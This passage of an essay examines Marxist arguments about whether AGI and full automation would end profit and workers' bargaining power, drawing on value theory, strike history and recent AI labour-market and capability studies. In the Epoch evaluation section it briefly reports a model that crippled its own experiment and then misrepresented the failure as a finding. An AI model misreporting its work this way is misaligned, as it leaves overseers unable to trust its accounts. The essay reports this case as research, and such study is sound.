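In *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, Song (2026) builds a formal model of this process in which machines may cost less than the wages they replace. If machines cost half as much, replacing three quarters of the wage bill in the table raises *c* from 80 to 87.5 instead of 95. The rate of profit is then 5/92.5, or about 5.4%, compared with 5% if the machines cost as much as the wages. Owners save on wages, but in Marx's theory they also lose the workers who produced the surplus.

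New kinds of work could slow the fall. In Song's model, total human labour shrinks only if automation removes work faster than the economy creates it. That shrinkage gets harder to avoid as automation advances. When machines go from doing half of all tasks to three quarters, the human share halves, so total work would have to double to keep everyone employed.

The model's basic version, however, holds the value of older equipment fixed, while automation would probably make that equipment cheaper as well. If *c* fell to 20 while *v* and *s* stayed at 5, the profit rate would return to 20%. Marx himself listed cheaper machinery among the forces that counteract the fall. Under his theory, the profit rate can therefore hold up for a long time while the workforce shrinks, and it must be zero only when nobody works at all. Even that conclusion depends on Song's initial assumption that AGI passes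 on value but never creates any.

### Wright's economic Turing test

In *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, an essay for *Cosmonaut*, Ian Wright (2021) tries to justify this assumption. (He is not the sociologist Erik Olin Wright.) He starts with a thought experiment modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which a judge must tell a machine from a person without seeing either. Wright imagines a taxi driver hidden in a box. Passengers can talk to the driver and pay by card, but can't see inside. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that does exactly the same work and costs the same as the driver's wage. Fares and costs don't change, so profit doesn't either. If the driver was producing surplus value, the robot seems to be producing it too.

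Marxists usually reply that value is a social relation between people, or that it means human labour time. Wright thinks this only repeats the claim in dispute. He also rejects the reply that humans are special because they can refuse to work, since profit also stops when machines break down. He may be right about value, but the same argument would be a mistake about leverage. A broken robot costs the company money but can't bargain, whereas striking drivers can offer to go back to work for higher pay.

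Wright himself answers that Marx was explaining changes in profit over time, while the experiment compares two static situations. He extends the test by supposing that Uber switches to robots while Lyft keeps human drivers. People start wanting restaurant meals delivered. Lyft's drivers notice and begin delivering food between rides, while Uber's robots go on driving taxis. Profits diverge because humans have "universal causal powers", meaning that they can work harder or find a better way of doing almost any job. A machine has only the particular powers its makers gave it.

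Wright had earlier worked on *Classical Econophysics* with Allin Cottrell, Paul Cockshott and Greg Michaelson, according to the P2P Foundation's page on the book. *Information, Work and Value* (Cottrell, Cockshott and colleagues, 2007), which appears to be an early draft of it, opens by comparing human labour with the work of engines, bees and horses. The comparison leads to a criterion of universal labour. A horse can pull a cart or a plough but can't weave or keep accounts, whereas a society can move people between all these tasks. Human labour can therefore serve as a common measure of what it takes to make different products.

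Renaud and Cockshott (2016) apply the criterion to robots, contrasting the universal machines that Turing and the playwright Karel Čapek imagined with a cloth-folding robot under development at their university. Like a horse, the cloth-folding robot fails the test because it has one job. But the criterion concerns only what a worker can do, so a robot that could take any job would pass.

AGI would pass both tests, since spotting a market for restaurant deliveries is an economically useful task. Wright largely concedes this. He expects future machines to become "hybrid capital", which can produce surplus value for a while before becoming obsolete, and thinks the line between human and machine labour will eventually disappear. His defence of Marx therefore holds for the robots of 2021 but not for AGI. Villarreal also accepts that a universal machine would require changes to Marx's theory and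 to socialist strategy.

### The reply from competition

In *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), also for *Cosmonaut*, Peter Ross complains that Wright has defended a theory Marx never held. For Marx, value arises from market exchange and from the unequal position of people who must sell their labour-power, not from human ingenuity. Ross gives the example of Einstein, who worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office. Special relativity transformed industry, but in Marx's terms only Einstein's work at the patent office could count towards anyone's profit.

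Ross says that machines create no surplus value because firms buy and sell them like any other commodity. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and makes goods worth $150,000 before it wears out. Other firms will buy the same robot and make the same goods, and the price of the goods will fall until a robot's lifetime output sells for $100,000. A monopolist could keep that price up, but Ross thinks the extra profit would come out of other firms' profits.

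Ross next imagines a robot that can copy itself. It works ten hours a day, spending four maintaining and copying itself and six making widgets. Anyone can have one for free, so under perfect competition the price of widgets falls to zero. The owner gets useful widgets every day but no profit. Ross calls this slavery rather than capitalism, because a robot that makes itself is not the product of a social division of labour, in which people specialise and exchange what they produce.

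Competition usually removes only unusually high profits, not all profit, as this argument requires. Firms that can earn a normal return elsewhere won't keep investing for nothing. Marx's own "price of production" includes an average profit on top of costs. Ross can get to zero profit only by assuming that the average is already zero, which is what he set out to show. Robots also need metal, energy and space, and people who own scarce mines or land could charge for them however cheap the robots became.

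The mathematician John von Neumann's model of economic growth makes the difficulty clearer. Renaud and Cockshott draw on his economics as well as his work on computers. In his model, production turns goods into more goods, and workers' food is just another input. Suppose that 100 robots, with the materials they need, can produce 110 robots and replace the materials within a year. Their owner's stock grows by 10% a year, and in von Neumann's model the rate of interest would also be 10%. A Marxist can insist that the new robots contain no labour and so have no value, but the owner still has ten more robots than a year earlier.

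### Kjøsen's perfect machines

Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, who co-wrote *Inhuman Power*, accepts Marx's theory of value but doubts that it applies only to humans. Marx distinguished human labour from the activity of animals because people plan, learn and can produce almost anything, while a bee builds only its comb. Kjøsen treats this as a description of a general ability that an AGI might also have. According to the online summary *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, he and his co-authors do not attribute this ability to narrow systems, however brilliant. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, made moves that people would call creative, but it could only play Go.

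However, being able to labour is not enough to create value. A firm that buys an AGI owns it as fixed capital, Marx's term for lasting equipment such as a loom, and the AGI only passes its own cost on to the products. Kjøsen considers a "perfect machine" that repairs and copies itself from raw materials and never wears out. It could make food and clothing so cheaply that human workers would produce the value of their wages in a few minutes and work the rest of the day for the owner. But this increases the surplus only while human workers are there to produce it.

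To create value, an AGI would have to stop being a machine in the economic sense. Marx described wage workers as free in two ways. They are free to sell their labour-power, because nobody owns them, and "free" of any property that would let them live without selling it. An AGI could occupy the same position if the law made it a person and it had to pay for its own electricity and computing power. If it covered these costs in four hours of a ten-hour day and its employer kept the product of the other six, it would be a wage worker, and the value it created in those six hours would be surplus value. Ross's slave robot works the same hours and needs the same upkeep, and differs only in that somebody owns it, so it doesn't sell its labour-power.

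Trading programs already make decisions that capitalists used to make, so software might also take over the employer's role and hire other AI systems. Capitalism would then have no human beings in it, a possibility that *Inhuman Power* considers. Kjøsen calls this "superintelligent barbarism", and Khreiche quotes the book's warning that humanity might become "outdated hardware".

The scenario is weak in practice because owners would have little reason to let it happen. A firm that owns an AGI keeps everything it makes and doesn't have to pay it a wage. Courts might grant AI systems legal personality for other reasons, or the systems might win it for themselves, but employers would be worse off. Kjøsen's reply is best read as a point about Marx's theory, showing that a Marxist can't rule out capitalism without humans merely by citing the labour theory of value.

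The British philosopher Nick Land reached a similar view from the opposite political side. He regards capitalism and AI as a single process, as the title of his 2014 essay *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence* suggests. In his account, profits pay for technology that earns more profit, and each round of investment makes the system less dependent on people. An article in a 2021 special issue of the journal New Proposals quotes a description of the result as "capital's emancipation from the human". Land welcomes this outcome and treats it as unstoppable. But firms can reinvest their profits only while states enforce contracts and property, and Land overlooks the years in which people could still make a state change those rules.

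### Who would buy the goods?

A more familiar objection, which does not need Marx's theory of value, is that workers are also customers. A firm gains by cutting its own wage bill, but it relies on other firms to keep paying the wages that buy its products. The British journalist Paul Mason, in *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, suggests that Marx might be proved right after all if machines do all the work and nobody earns any money.

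*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) models the problem with a production function, an equation for how much an economy can make from given inputs. In this model, when AGI can replace people at every task, output depends only on capital and AGI, wages fall to zero, and owners receive the whole surplus. The paper predicts that without a basic income or a tax on AI, demand would collapse in a self-reinforcing slump.

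The equation can't establish that last step, because it describes only what an economy can make. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion of goods a year, and full automation then removes all wages. Whether anyone buys those goods depends on what the owners do with their income.

| Spending, in billions | Before | Owners keep their old habits | Owners and state spend more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' consumption | $60 | $0 | $0 |
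| Owners' consumption | $15 | $15 | $30 |
| Investment | $15 | $15 | $45 |
| State | $10 | $10 | $25 |
| Total | $100 | $40 | $100 |

In the middle column, firms can't sell $60 billion worth of goods, so they cut production and the slump begins. In the last column everything sells, but the economy produces fewer cheap clothes and family cars, and more mansions, power stations, robots and weapons. Even in Marx's account the surplus never went to workers. As Wright explains, owners spend their profits on luxuries and on new equipment for their firms.

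Investment has to supply most of the demand in this example, and firms normally invest because they expect to sell something later. Owners might be content to have machines build more machines as long as this increased their wealth or their power over rivals, but their mood could change quickly. Changing what an economy makes also takes time, since a children's shoe factory cannot start making rockets overnight. Rapid automation could well cause a severe depression, even if an economy without wage-earning customers is eventually possible.

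The state could also give people money to spend. *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) presents a companion model in which wages tend towards zero as AGI capital grows, and people's consumption depends on transfers of wealth, taxes on AGI capital and a basic income. These payments would restore consumer spending, but they would not make owners depend on customers as they once depended on workers. If the state taxes an owner $20 and gives it to somebody who spends it on the owner's bread, the owner gets the $20 back but has given up the bread. If that customer joined a boycott, the owner would keep the bread. One owner might still lose sales to another, but owners as a group would keep goods they could use themselves.

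Workers' savings also help pay for investment, so automation could undermine itself by destroying the incomes from which people save. The economists Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff raised this danger in 2012. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation could continue without workers' savings. They treat AI as "artificial labour", which does the work of a person but which people can own and accumulate like capital. "Breakaway" comes when the owners of capital and artificial labour save enough to maintain the machines and automate further.

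Suppose the next year of automation costs $30 billion and owners save 40% of their income. If capital earns $50 billion and artificial labour earns $20 billion, owners save $28 billion and need another $2 billion from workers' savings. Once artificial labour earns $40 billion, owners save $36 billion and can fund the automation themselves. Edhan and Hellman find that automation can move an economy towards this point even when the latest step slightly reduces total output, because it shifts income to owners, whose savings fund further automation. Investors may also start relying less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they expect wages to disappear eventually.

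Their model concerns how to pay for automation, so it can't show that every product would have a buyer. It does rebut one form of the demand objection, that owners would run out of money to invest once they stopped paying wages. It also identifies a second way owners depend on workers now but might not later.

### Would the end of profit give workers power?

Even if the value theorists are right and profit would vanish, somebody would still own the machines. The Belgian Marxist Ernest Mandel, whom Ross quotes, called full automation "the absolute inner limit of the capitalist mode of production" and concluded that capital would resist automation beyond a certain point, so full automation could never arrive under capitalism. If he was right, premise 3 of the leverage argument fails as long as private owners are in charge.

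Ross doubts that the resistance would last, because each firm still gains by automating before its competitors. To stop, owners would have to act together against their separate interests, probably through a state that restricted automation by law, but even then rival states would be tempted to keep automating. Mandel describes a good reason for capitalists as a class to stop, but he needs to explain how they would do it.

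In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx made the bolder inference that technology would cause a revolution if it reduced the absolute number of workers a nation needed, because most of the population would be "out of the running". These people would have a motive to revolt and, in Cohen's terms, the need and the numbers. But they would have no role in production, and Marx does not explain how they would win.

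Ross's example suggests how workers could lose. The owner of the self-copying robot makes no profit, yet gets a fresh supply of widgets every day. If the robots grow food, build houses and guard the property, the owner can live very well without selling anything. Slave-owners in the ancient world ruled for centuries without the surplus value that Marx found in capitalism, and they had to fear that their slaves would stop working, which robot owners would not. Ross writes that the choice between socialism and "techno-slavery" will be "up to the class struggle", and reports Marx's conviction that socialism would win, but that conviction assumed that production would need workers.

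An order like this might not count as capitalism, since it would have no wages and perhaps no profit. Value theorists could then claim to have been right that capitalism cannot run without workers, but people who don't own the machines would still be shut out. Socialists want to end capitalism in order to bring in common ownership, and the collapse of profit would not by itself transfer ownership of the machines. The leverage argument can meet this objection by slightly revising its conclusion to say that workers lose the power to replace class rule, whether or not that rule is still capitalist.

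The theory of falling profit is more useful to socialists as a forecast of trouble before full automation. In the profit-rate example, the rate has dropped from 20% to 5% while a quarter of the wage bill remains. Owners who live on interest and dividends would by then be struggling, and those who control energy or robots might let the others go bankrupt. The ruling class would be divided, and workers could still shut down some ports and power stations. But a slump also puts people out of work and drains union funds. Workers who want to take over the machines during such a crisis will have to do so before the owners learn to run them without anyone's help.

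## Has automation weakened workers so far?

Full automation has not happened yet, but owners have been reducing their dependence on particular workers for more than a century. They did so when industrial countries moved from coal to oil and when ports began handling cargo in containers.

### From coal to oil

By the late nineteenth century, industrial countries relied on coal for nearly all their energy. The miners who dug it and the railway workers who carried it were a small part of the workforce, but everyone else needed the coal they supplied. The political theorist Timothy Mitchell, who wrote *Carbon Democracy* (2011), told the Transnational Institute (TNI, 2024) that this gave workers unprecedented political power because a general strike could shut down a country's energy system. *Five theses on sabotage in the shadow of fossil capital*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*,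 points to the railway lines between mines and factories as a place where a stoppage could do great damage.

*Democracy and fossil fuels* quotes Mitchell's explanation that miners' strikes succeeded because coal connected the pits to every factory, office and home that used steam or electricity. The miners had what Silver calls workplace power, on a national scale. Mitchell rejects the idea that the strikes succeeded because miners lived in isolated, close-knit villages. People elsewhere also wanted a less precarious life, he argues, but they had no effective way to make the powerful listen.

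Oil production needed fewer workers than coal mining, and they stayed above ground, where managers could watch them. Pumps and pipelines carried much of the oil, and a tanker could change course if a strike closed one port. Energy Humanities' *Carbon Democracy* stresses that a liquid fuel let companies bypass workers in the Middle East who might have cut off the supply. *How coal and oil impact democracy differently* (Morris, 2017) says that, in Mitchell's account, oil was a way to restrain democratic demands as well as a fuel. In Mitchell's own summary, coal made mass democracy possible and oil "set its limits".

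British miners' strikes give this account some support. In 1972 and 1974 the miners cut deliveries to power stations and won large pay rises. The government put industry on a three-day week during the second dispute, called an election and lost power. Margaret Thatcher's government built up coal stocks before the strike of 1984–85, and the electricity board burned far more oil during it. The miners gave up after a year. Oil was only part of the reason, since many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working and the police kept roads open. But it did reduce the disruption the strike caused each day, as a machine that can cover for absent workers would.

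Mitchell's account fits other events less well. Western European welfare states grew fastest between 1945 and the mid-1970s, when oil was replacing coal. Oil workers could also have great power in states that depended on oil exports. In late 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut off most of the country's exports and helped bring down the Shah. The change of fuel took leverage away from one group of workers in the countries that burned coal, but it did not remove workers' leverage in general, partly because the same countries were building many car plants that a few hundred people could stop.

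### The docks

In 1960 the dockers' union on the US Pacific coast, led by Harry Bridges, agreed to let employers mechanise. It gave up many of the rules that its members had used to protect jobs, which limited how much a gang could lift and set how many people it must include. In return, employers promised not to lay off registered dockers and paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. Casual workers, who were not fully registered, had much weaker protection.

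Containers then spread quickly. A crane could lift a whole steel box onto a lorry, so dockers no longer had to carry sacks and crates out of a ship's hold. The port of New York had more than 30,000 longshoremen in the early 1950s and only a few thousand by the end of the century. On the Pacific coast, the union's members came to doubt the bargain. They struck for more than four months in 1971–72, partly over who would pack and unpack containers.

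Employers still depended heavily on the dockers who remained. In 2002 they locked out about 10,500 of them at 29 Pacific ports, and the stoppage disrupted trade so badly that President George W. Bush obtained a court order to reopen the ports after ten days. The employers eventually won the right to introduce scanners and other new technology, but had to guarantee the jobs of the existing clerks.

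About 45,000 dockers on the US Atlantic and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days from 1 October 2024, in their first coastwide stoppage since 1977. Employers offered a rise of about 62% over six years, which would take the top basic rate from $39 to $63 an hour, and both sides left automation to further talks. The January 2025 settlement, which runs until September 2030, kept a ban on fully automated equipment but allowed employers to bring in semi-automated cranes if they also hired more workers.

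As in the earlier example of a partly automated port, the remaining dockers each had more leverage than before. But the much larger number of dockers whom the ports would once have hired gained nothing. Politics also mattered in 2024, when President Biden declined to use his legal power to suspend the strike and Donald Trump publicly backed the union's position on automation before the final deal.

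The ban on full automation depends on the union's ability to strike again when the contract ends. Ports in Rotterdam and Qingdao already run terminals with driverless vehicles and remotely controlled cranes. If American employers could build similar terminals beyond the union's reach, or keep existing terminals running during a strike, dockers might be unable to renew the ban.

### Why workers' power has returned elsewhere

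Silver's research offers the best historical reason to doubt that such losses are permanent. She and her colleagues counted reports of labour unrest in the *New York Times* and *The Times* of London since 1870. In *Workers of the World*, his review of Silver's *Forces of Labor*, Moody notes that her evidence runs to the mid-1990s and that she accepts that mobile capital pushes wages down. But she denies that this leads to an endless race to the bottom, since new labour movements formed where firms moved.

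Silver sums up her history of the car industry in the phrase "where capital goes, conflict goes". She borrows the term "spatial fix" from the geographer David Harvey for a firm's attempt to escape labour trouble by moving, which only postpones the trouble. Films For Action's *Struggles at the Point of Production* extends the pattern to China, where manufacturers went looking for cheap and docile labour and later faced a wave of strikes.

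Workers' strength has also moved between industries. Silver finds in *The Time-Space Mapping of World Labor Unrest* that the main sites of protest change as new industries become dominant. Textile workers were at the centre of labour unrest in the nineteenth century and car workers in the twentieth. Investors who left a troublesome industry for a more profitable one had to recruit workers in the new industry too.

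In all these cases, production still needed workers after capital had moved. Full automation would end this pattern, because a new plant run entirely by robots would have no workforce to organise. A new industry would not give workers leverage either if AGI could do its work from the first day.

Silver's pattern could continue until full automation. Companies building data centres need electricians, construction crews and people who make chips, and some of these workers are very hard to replace. Her evidence is good reason to expect new strongholds under partial automation, but it can't show that they would appear under full automation, because nothing in the period she studied came close to it.

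### Unions, strikes and wages before AI

Workers in the United States had lost a great deal of power well before the release of ChatGPT. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, union members made up 20.1% of employees in 1983 and 9.9% in 2024. Across the rich countries of the OECD, the share fell from about 30% in 1985 to about 15% by 2023.

Strikes have become much rarer too. The Bureau counted 470 stoppages of at least 1,000 workers in 1952 and only five in 2009. The number then partly recovered. In 2023, when screenwriters, actors and car workers all struck, about 16.7 million working days were lost in 33 large stoppages, the most days since 2000. The next year had 31 large stoppages, but only about 3.4 million days were lost because the stoppages were shorter or smaller. Strikes may also be rare because employers fear a union enough to concede without one, but falling membership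 makes that explanation unlikely for most of this period.

Labour's share is the portion of business income, after paying suppliers, that goes to workers. In American businesses outside farming, it fell from about 63% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016 and about 54% in late 2025. Wages can still rise while this share falls, if output rises faster.

Economists disagree about how much of this decline automation caused. Employers also moved factories abroad, governments made it harder to organise, and a few very profitable companies with small payrolls took a larger part of the market. Sweden's factories are among the most heavily robotised in the world, yet about two thirds of its employees belong to unions, which suggests that automation alone does not determine union membership. Generative AI cannot be the main cause of the decline, because most of the fall in membership and much of the fall in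 labour's share of income came before it.

### What has AI done to jobs and pay?

Employers might use AI to hold down wages, to replace some workers, or to do without workers altogether. These are different claims, though people often treat them as one. Only the last is a premise of the argument about leverage, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

| Claim | What would support it | What it would mean for a strike |
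|---|---|---|
| AI lowers wages | Slower pay growth in jobs that use AI | It still hurts the employer if the work still needs people |
| AI replaces some workers | Fewer people employed in those jobs | Fewer people can take part, but each may be harder to replace |
| AI makes all workers unnecessary | Machines that can do every task production needs | It costs owners nothing |

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in occupations highly exposed to AI, and no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to sort 321 occupations by exposure, then compared pay and employment from 2015 to 2025. They conclude that firms are taking the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff, and estimate the loss at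 $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

That conclusion is doubtful. The decline was 24.3% among service workers and 10.7% in the lowest-paid quarter, with no significant effect among top earners. Low-paid workers had won unusually large rises during the labour shortages after the pandemic, and those rises were fading by 2023. In a comparison that starts in that year, the end of the shortages could easily look like an effect of AI.

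The strongest evidence that AI replaces some workers comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data on millions of Americans from ADP, which handles the pay of about one worker in six (Fortune, 2026). It finds no widespread job loss across the economy up to June 2026. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

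Most of the 19% gap comes from reduced hiring rather than dismissals of young staff. For example, a group of firms might employ 100 young programmers, of whom 30 leave or turn 26 each year. If the firms recruit only 11 replacements, they have 81 after a year without laying anyone off. The people who would have filled the other 19 jobs never join the workplace, so they cannot organise or strike there. A union may find this harder to fight than a redundancy plan, because its members have not lost anything yet.

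Critics have suggested other causes. Fortune reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, while others pointed to the technology industry's earlier hiring spree, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Torsten Slok, who co-wrote the wage study, attributes the trouble to a labour market in which firms do little hiring or firing. Brynjolfsson answered, "Whatever it is, it's not going away." The trouble's persistence doesn't show what caused it, but the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* tests several of these explanations. The gap remains after excluding technology firms and computer jobs, and after allowing for interest rates and remote work. It is concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists workers.

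The revision also gives reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when the comparison allows for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the pattern is stronger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In the November 2025 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a 16% relative decline after allowing for changes that affected whole firms. 冷眸 (2026), who summarised the revision for the Chinese business site Huxiu, notes that this kind of adjustment now makes the results more sensitive to how the model is built. The researchers call their findings early descriptive indicators and do not present them as causal estimates.

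Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a government household survey to test whether AI was shutting recent graduates out of work. They reasoned that if it was, these graduates' unemployment should have jumped in the summer of 2026, when AI was in wide use and a new class was looking for jobs. Their unemployment rate did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly that summer either.

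Both studies could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a shop manager reduces employment in an exposed occupation without becoming unemployed. The two studies also cover different groups, since many workers aged 22 to 25 have no degree. If people are moving into other work, AI is making some skilled jobs harder to enter, but employers still need these workers elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, updated in October 2026, shows employment of home health aides growing faster among young workers than among older ones. But home care usually pays much less than programming, so moving from one to the other would still be a serious loss for these workers.

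The Stanford researchers find that firms have adjusted employment rather than base pay, nearly the opposite of what Edlich and Slok report. The Stanford payroll data are more convincing because they follow individual workers month by month and separate them by age. On balance, the evidence moderately supports the claim that AI is replacing some workers at the start of their careers, and weakly supports the claim that it is already lowering wages.

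Few workers say they have lost a job to AI. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, roughly 6% had got a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. Three per cent of this sample is fewer than 40 people, so the true figure could easily be 2% or 4%. Workers also may not know why an employer let them go, and the survey can't count jobs that firms decided not to advertise.

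Employers' announcements also suggest a small effect so far. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 1.2 million job cuts announced by American employers in 2025, and employers gave AI as a reason for about 55,000 of them. That figure depends on the reasons companies choose to give. Some managers may tell investors that AI has made staff unnecessary rather than admit that sales are poor, while others may not mention AI because they want to avoid bad publicity.

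### The Hollywood writers' strike

In 2023 about 11,500 film and television writers struck for 148 days, and actors joined them in July. The issues included AI, pay from streaming, and the number of writers on each show. The writers had strong workplace power because studios soon ran out of scripts, and the AI systems of the time couldn't write replacements that studios would use.

Under the contract they won, a studio may not treat AI output as a writer's work, so it can't use a machine-written draft to reduce a writer's credit or fee. It may not force writers to use AI, and it must tell them if any material it gives them was generated by AI. Writers may use AI if the company agrees. The union made sure that using AI would not save studios much on writers' pay, which removed part of the reason to replace them, but it did not try to ban the technology.

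The clearest gap in the contract, which ran until 1 May 2026, was that it did not settle whether companies could train AI on writers' scripts. The two sides could not agree, so the union only reserved the right to object. In December 2024 it urged the studios in a letter to take legal action against technology companies that had used dialogue from tens of thousands of films and television episodes. Disney and Universal did sue the image company Midjourney in June 2025, but over their own characters. Writers therefore had little control over whether their past work would be used to build AI that could replace them.

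The contract also couldn't make studios commission more shows. By the union's count, television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season, mainly because studios were cutting back after years of heavy spending on streaming and because the strike had stopped production. The contract's rule about credits doesn't help writers who have no work. The strike shows that workers can still set terms for AI while an industry needs them, but to keep those terms they must be able to threaten another costly strike each time the contract expires.

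### How close is AI to replacing everyone?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives a set of mostly software tasks to skilled people and to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. By November 2026 public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

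If that rate continued, models would reach a working year of 2,000 hours after a little more than six doublings, around autumn 2028. Measurement errors would not change this date much. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis, finds that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is only about four months of progress at METR's rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

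Whether the tasks resemble ordinary work matters more. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that developers can train models most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR also set tasks that required judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

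OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers work that the company's researchers give to AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives its main figures. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Better models might not explain the whole improvement, because researchers may also have learned which tasks to delegate.

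By METR's definition, these figures imply a horizon of about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours that public models reach in METR's tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison for tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and finds that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. If the two measures grew equally fast, a factor of 33 would delay a milestone by only about 18 months. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, and if so, nobody can use METR's curve to predict when full automation will arrive.

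An agent that succeeds half the time can save a researcher many hours, but it can't run a project alone. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing each of five tasks in a row, it will finish all five only about 2% of the time unless somebody corrects its mistakes. Agents also do better at some jobs than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring model training but failed at 75% of complex coding jobs on the software that runs finished models. The people who do the remaining work could still halt a project.

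AI researchers have reason to worry. The Rundown AI describes a survey in which OpenAI's median researcher would hypothetically give up 40% of the team's staff in exchange for three months' access to leading agents. Interviewees complained about the agents' judgement and credited humans with the sampled ideas behind one recent model, but they also said an agent had helped produce key insights for its successor. AI researchers are among the best-paid employees in the world because few people can do their work, and they may be among the first to lose the protection this scarcity gives them.

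The research group Epoch AI has tested AI models on its staff's work, such as planning studies and designing charts, and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of the models' work or sent it back for revision. In one experiment, a model limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of runs produced none, then presented this as a discovery about the systems it was testing. But Epoch had already dropped one kind of chart from the test because a model could usually make it in a single try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

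In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models, including the top two on Epoch's general index of AI ability. None met the employee standard on any task, though two of the six matched an outside contractor at analysing a data centre. Many firms accept work below the standard of a research institute, so they could automate some of these jobs sooner than Epoch can.

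All three sets of tests involve work on a computer, but full automation would also require machines that can cook, nurse and repair roofs. Factories around the world had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, but most repeat a narrow task in a space set up for them. Amazon announced its millionth warehouse robot in 2025 and still employed about 1.5 million people. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, so machines can take over a complete physical job outside a factory. Companies have also tried human-shaped robots on assembly lines, though mostly for simple jobs such as loading parts. Building a machine that could do all of this work, and switch between jobs as a person does, would be a much larger step.

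The claim that AI makes all workers unnecessary is therefore false in late 2026, and neither the payroll data nor the layoffs show that it will become true. The case for expecting it rests on how fast the technology is improving. AI is improving at computer tasks quickly enough that full automation of office work within several years is a serious possibility. The timing for physical work is much less certain, partly because even a perfect robot design would take years to manufacture in the numbers needed to replace billions of people. If office work is automated first, the workers with the most leverage may be those who build and maintain power stations, chip factories and robots.

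## Why do many Marxists expect workers to keep their leverage?

In 2026 the companies building AI still rely on miners, electricians, chip makers and people who label data, and many Marxists see no reason for this to change. Some doubt that full automation will ever come. Others expect machines to do far more but think workers will keep their leverage anyway. Others say that socialists should worry about what employers are doing now, but a claim about employers today can be true without counting against an argument about AGI.

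### Is automation a story that employers tell?

In her 2018 essay *The Automation Charade*, the writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor describes a restaurant customer who was amazed that an app knew his lunch would be ready twenty minutes early. The server told him that she had sent the message herself. Taylor calls this "fauxtomation". In *Performing Automation*, Pendergrast explains the term as an exaggerated claim of automation that hides or devalues human work.

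Taylor accepts that machines destroy jobs. The art website e-flux quotes a passage in which she grants that digital photography ruined Kodak and that cash machines replaced many bank tellers. She objects to the phrase "robots are taking our jobs" because it leaves out the capitalists who buy the robots, partly to weaken workers.

The historian Jason Resnikoff traces this way of talking to the American car industry. His *Contesting the Idea of Progress* recounts how a Ford vice president coined the word "automation" after the Second World War, when the company was fighting its union and re-equipping its plants. The word made a management policy look like the natural course of industry. Union leaders were unsure how to respond. At a 1957 meeting of ten large American unions, Sylvia Gottlieb of the telephone workers' union warned that the labour movement might become known as "weepers" if it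 only complained.

A reviewer of Resnikoff's book *Labor's End* sums up automation as "another euphemism for the speedup". The meatpackers' union let employers bring in power tools in return for somewhat better pensions and the right to transfer to other jobs. It sent members who lost their jobs on training courses, which its president later said had prepared them to be "unemployed at a higher level of skill". The union fell apart, yet meatpacking still needs a lot of labour, much of it non-union. In offices, employers bought early computers to save on clerks, then hired even more clerical workers, many of them poorly paid women who punched data onto cards all day.

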